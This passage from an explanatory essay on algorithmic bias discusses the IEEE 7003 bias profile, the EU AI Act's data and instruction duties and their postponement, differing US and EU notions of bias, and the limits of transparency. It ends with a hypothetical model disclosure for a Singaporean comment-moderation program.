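The last two correspond to sources of bias that Danks and London identified: use in the wrong setting and misinterpretation. The maker of the self-driving car trained in Pittsburgh would have to state that boundary, so a British buyer would know the car had not been tested on the left side of the road. IEEE's example of misinterpretation is confusing correlation with causation. Suppose a student-success model finds that students who frequently visit the library tend to graduate. Making library visits compulsory would probably raise graduation rates less than the university hoped.

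The IEEE 7003-2024 standard centres on a "bias profile", a running record of a developer's decisions about bias. According to DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), a summary by a law firm that sells help with such work, developers build the profile by identifying the people who influence the system and the people it affects, and assessing how bias could harm each group. They check that the data represent these people, particularly marginalised groups, and record what they included or excluded.

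They also watch for two kinds of change after release. "Data drift" is a change in the data that reach the system, as when a lending app trained on data from city dwellers starts to get applications from villages. "Concept drift" is a change in what the data mean. For example, an Indian lending app might treat a long list of phone contacts as a sign of reliability, but that signal could stop working once people move their contacts to a messaging service. Without a record of the original assumptions, a later team might not know what to check.

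Such a record might have helped the couples in the medical residency match. If the designers had written down their assumption that each graduate chooses a job independently, someone reading the record twenty years later might have noticed that this was no longer true.

IEEE says the profile should help developers optimise "productive bias" and reduce harmful bias, but developers must still make a moral judgement about which is which. The operator of the matchmaking site could record its caste-based ranking as productive because most of its users like it. An outsider who read this would at least know what to object to, so the profile is most useful if someone outside the company can see it.

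### Data and instructions under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of the same matters. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include programs for hiring, lending and grading exams, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law lists these uses, so developers cannot avoid the rules just by deciding that the stakes are low.

Article 10 of the Act requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Data sets must also take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the developer intends people to use the system. A company that trained a skin program on American patients and wanted to sell it in Spain would have to consider how Spanish patients and clinics differ. The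 duty also covers behaviour, so a lender would have to consider whether people share phones.

Developers must also examine their data for biases that could damage health, violate fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against those biases. They must identify gaps in the data and state their assumptions about what the data measure. Developers of a university's model of student success, for example, might assume that first-year grades measure success. For a program that doesn't learn from data, such as a set of hand-written rules, these duties cover only the data used to test it.

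The Act requires developers to match their data to the setting only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and developers describe that purpose themselves. A company could therefore say that its program is only for large research hospitals and do nothing about rural clinics. The Act makes this harder by also requiring developers to warn of risks to health and rights from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If everyone in the industry knows that rural clinics buy such programs, a company would struggle to call their use unforeseeable.

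Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the system. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must be clear and complete and must cover at least:

- the intended purpose
- the level of accuracy, how the developer measured it, and known circumstances that could affect it
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
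- how people should oversee the system
- when appropriate, how well it works for specific groups
- when appropriate, relevant information about the data used to train and test it

Article 13 covers much of what Giunchiglia and colleagues want developers to disclose. It does not expressly require developers to say who labelled the data or which standard of fairness they chose, although either might count as relevant information about the data. The phrase "when appropriate" also leaves room for argument. A developer may think it inappropriate to publish figures for a small group because they are unreliable, while the group may think buyers should know about that unreliability.

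The instructions are for deployers, so a job applicant rejected by a program will not receive them under this article. The applicant depends on the employer to read and act on them.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July 2026, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By that update, the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A company that follows these official standards can presume that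 it complies with the matching parts of the Act, but a company that follows only the IEEE standard cannot.

Many older systems will be exempt from the new duties. The rules for high-risk systems will cover a hiring program first sold in November 2027 only if someone significantly changes its design after the rules take effect. This gives the company selling it a reason to leave a flawed design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

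The amending law also makes some audits easier. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, an auditor has to know people's ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as sensitive. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amending law extends this permission to organisations that deploy those systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems. They may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

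The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* confirm. They include telling people that they are talking to a machine, but a user who is told this still doesn't know whose idea of normal the machine reflects.

### Governments that mean different things by bias

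The AI Act requires developers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination under EU law, but EU law sets no numerical threshold for discrimination. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell explain in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that European judges largely decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disparity is too large and whether it is justified. A developer therefore cannot prove that a program is lawful just by running a standard test.

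van Nuenen, Ferrer and colleagues, in *Transparency for whom?*, give a simple example of why the setting matters. An insurer's program charges smokers more than non-smokers. Whether this is discrimination depends on whether the setting justifies treating smokers as a higher risk, and comparing the two prices cannot settle that. For life insurance it probably does. If a landlord used the same program to set rents, he would need a different argument.

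In the United States, a July 2025 order by President Trump, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, used "unbiased" in another sense. It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and are ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not build into models. It also criticized a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

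The European rules therefore mainly concern how a system treats groups of people, while the American order mainly concerns whether its answers are true and politically neutral. Suppose a language model answers political questions neutrally but ranks women lower for no good reason when an employer uses it to sort applications. This could be illegal discrimination in Europe without breaking either principle of the order. Bias has more than one legal meaning even within the United States, where employment law might still forbid the ranking. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers practices with a disparate impact on protected groups.

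Under the order, a developer could build in an ideological judgement if users could readily see it. The developer could show this by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results, and did not have to reveal the model's weights. The disclosure proposed in step 6 of the argument is very similar, although it comes from writers with quite different politics. But the order was also based on the assumption that neutrality is possible, which Murray-Rust and colleagues deny. People who see inclusion as a matter of justice will not accept that leaving it out is neutral.

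A 2019 set of Chinese principles, which van Nuenen and colleagues also describe, calls for eliminating bias and discrimination in data collection and algorithm design. Governments can easily agree on such a goal because it doesn't specify what would count as success.

### When disclosure fails its readers

van Nuenen and colleagues imagine a woman called Denise, whose bank rejects her application for life insurance within minutes. The bank's engineers, her lawyer and Denise all want to know what happened, but they need different answers. The engineers want to know whether the data or the model is at fault. The lawyer wants to know which legal rules the program follows and whether the decision was justified. Denise wants to know where the bank got her data, whether being a Black woman counted against her, and what will happen to her children if she dies uninsured. The technical details only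 make her head spin.

A single document will probably fail at least two of them. In the story, the bank publishes a list of the features its program uses, including membership in certain Facebook groups. The lawyer notices that one group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. The program may therefore be using membership in the group as a stand-in for genetic information. Denise could have read the same list and noticed only that it included a group she had joined.

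Developers can address this by writing separate disclosures for separate readers. They should also test them, because the experts who understand a model best are often poor judges of whether an explanation helps anyone else, as van Nuenen and colleagues note. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Denise would learn more from hearing what would have changed the bank's answer than from a general description of the program. Even a good explanation of how the bank decided would not show that the decision was lawful or fair.

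Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) that transparency can leave individuals responsible for finding, interpreting and acting on information. They add that it achieves little if the people who see a problem have no power over those who caused it. A company can also bury an important fact among unimportant ones, so that a user has to read 80 pages to learn that a program works badly in her language.

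A disclosure can work even if not everyone reads it. Few shoppers could check the figures on a nutritional label, but a journalist or a rival company can, and the manufacturer knows this. A hospital that reads a model card and refuses to buy the model protects patients who have never heard of model cards. This works only if a competent reader has the power to act, so laws need to give regulators and independent auditors both access and authority.

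Developers can also use disclosure to shift the blame. The developer of the skin program might tell an injured patient that the clinic had read the warning about older patients and used the program anyway. The best protection is to require developers to fix biases as well as disclose them. The AI Act does this to some extent, since it requires developers to take measures against the biases they find.

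Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets, which international agreements protect. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that under a 2016 European directive, other interests, such as detecting wrongdoing, can override secrecy. Much of what step 6 calls for is also not very secret. A rival would gain little from learning that a program is meant for Singaporean moderators, or that its raters came from Britain. The objection is stronger for source code and training data, which a company could show to an auditor in confidence.

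Publishing more can also harm people. A description of a few raters from a small minority might identify them, so developers should describe raters in groups large enough to hide individuals. A list of features that look harmless may falsely reassure readers, because a program can infer race or religion from a combination of them. Van Nuenen and colleagues mention a proposal to require firms to give a plausible causal reason why each variable should predict the outcome. The bank might easily explain why age affects life expectancy but struggle to explain why membership in a Facebook group does.

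### A model disclosure

Tapis (Malay for "filter") is a hypothetical program that holds back offensive comments on news sites in Singapore. Its disclosure is short enough for a busy editor to read and includes the developers' standard and the main argument against it. An editor could learn from it that Tapis protects Indian readers less well than others and ask a moderator to check more comments about them. A publisher in Malaysia could learn that nobody has tested the program there.

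| Item | What the developers disclose |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Tapis holds back comments that may be offensive until a moderator has read them. Publishers should not use it to ban people or report them to anyone. |
| Intended users | Moderators at news sites in Singapore |
| People affected | Readers who write comments, and the people they write about |
| Languages | Standard English and Singlish. Tapis sends every comment in Malay, Mandarin or Tamil to a moderator because nobody has tested it in those languages. |
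| Training data | 40,000 comments that two Singaporean news sites received in 2024 and 2025. People over 65 wrote very few of them. |
| Raters | 20 Chinese, 20 Malay and 20 Indian residents of Singapore. Two people from each group rated each comment. |
| Standard | A comment is offensive if both raters from any one group say so. The developers rejected a majority vote because it would overlook comments that offend only one group. Their rule holds back more comments, and people who put free debate first may prefer the vote. |
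| Test results, October 2026 | Tapis held back 90% of the comments that offended both Chinese raters, 88% of those that offended both Malay raters and 79% of those that offended both Indian raters. It wrongly held back 5% of harmless comments in standard English and 12% in Singlish. |
| Known faults | Tapis often misses sarcasm and recent slang. |
| Next test | April 2027. The developers will publish the results even if they are worse. |
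| Notice to writers | "A program held back your comment because it resembles comments that some readers found offensive. A moderator will read it today. If you disagree with the decision, you can ask a second moderator to look at it." |
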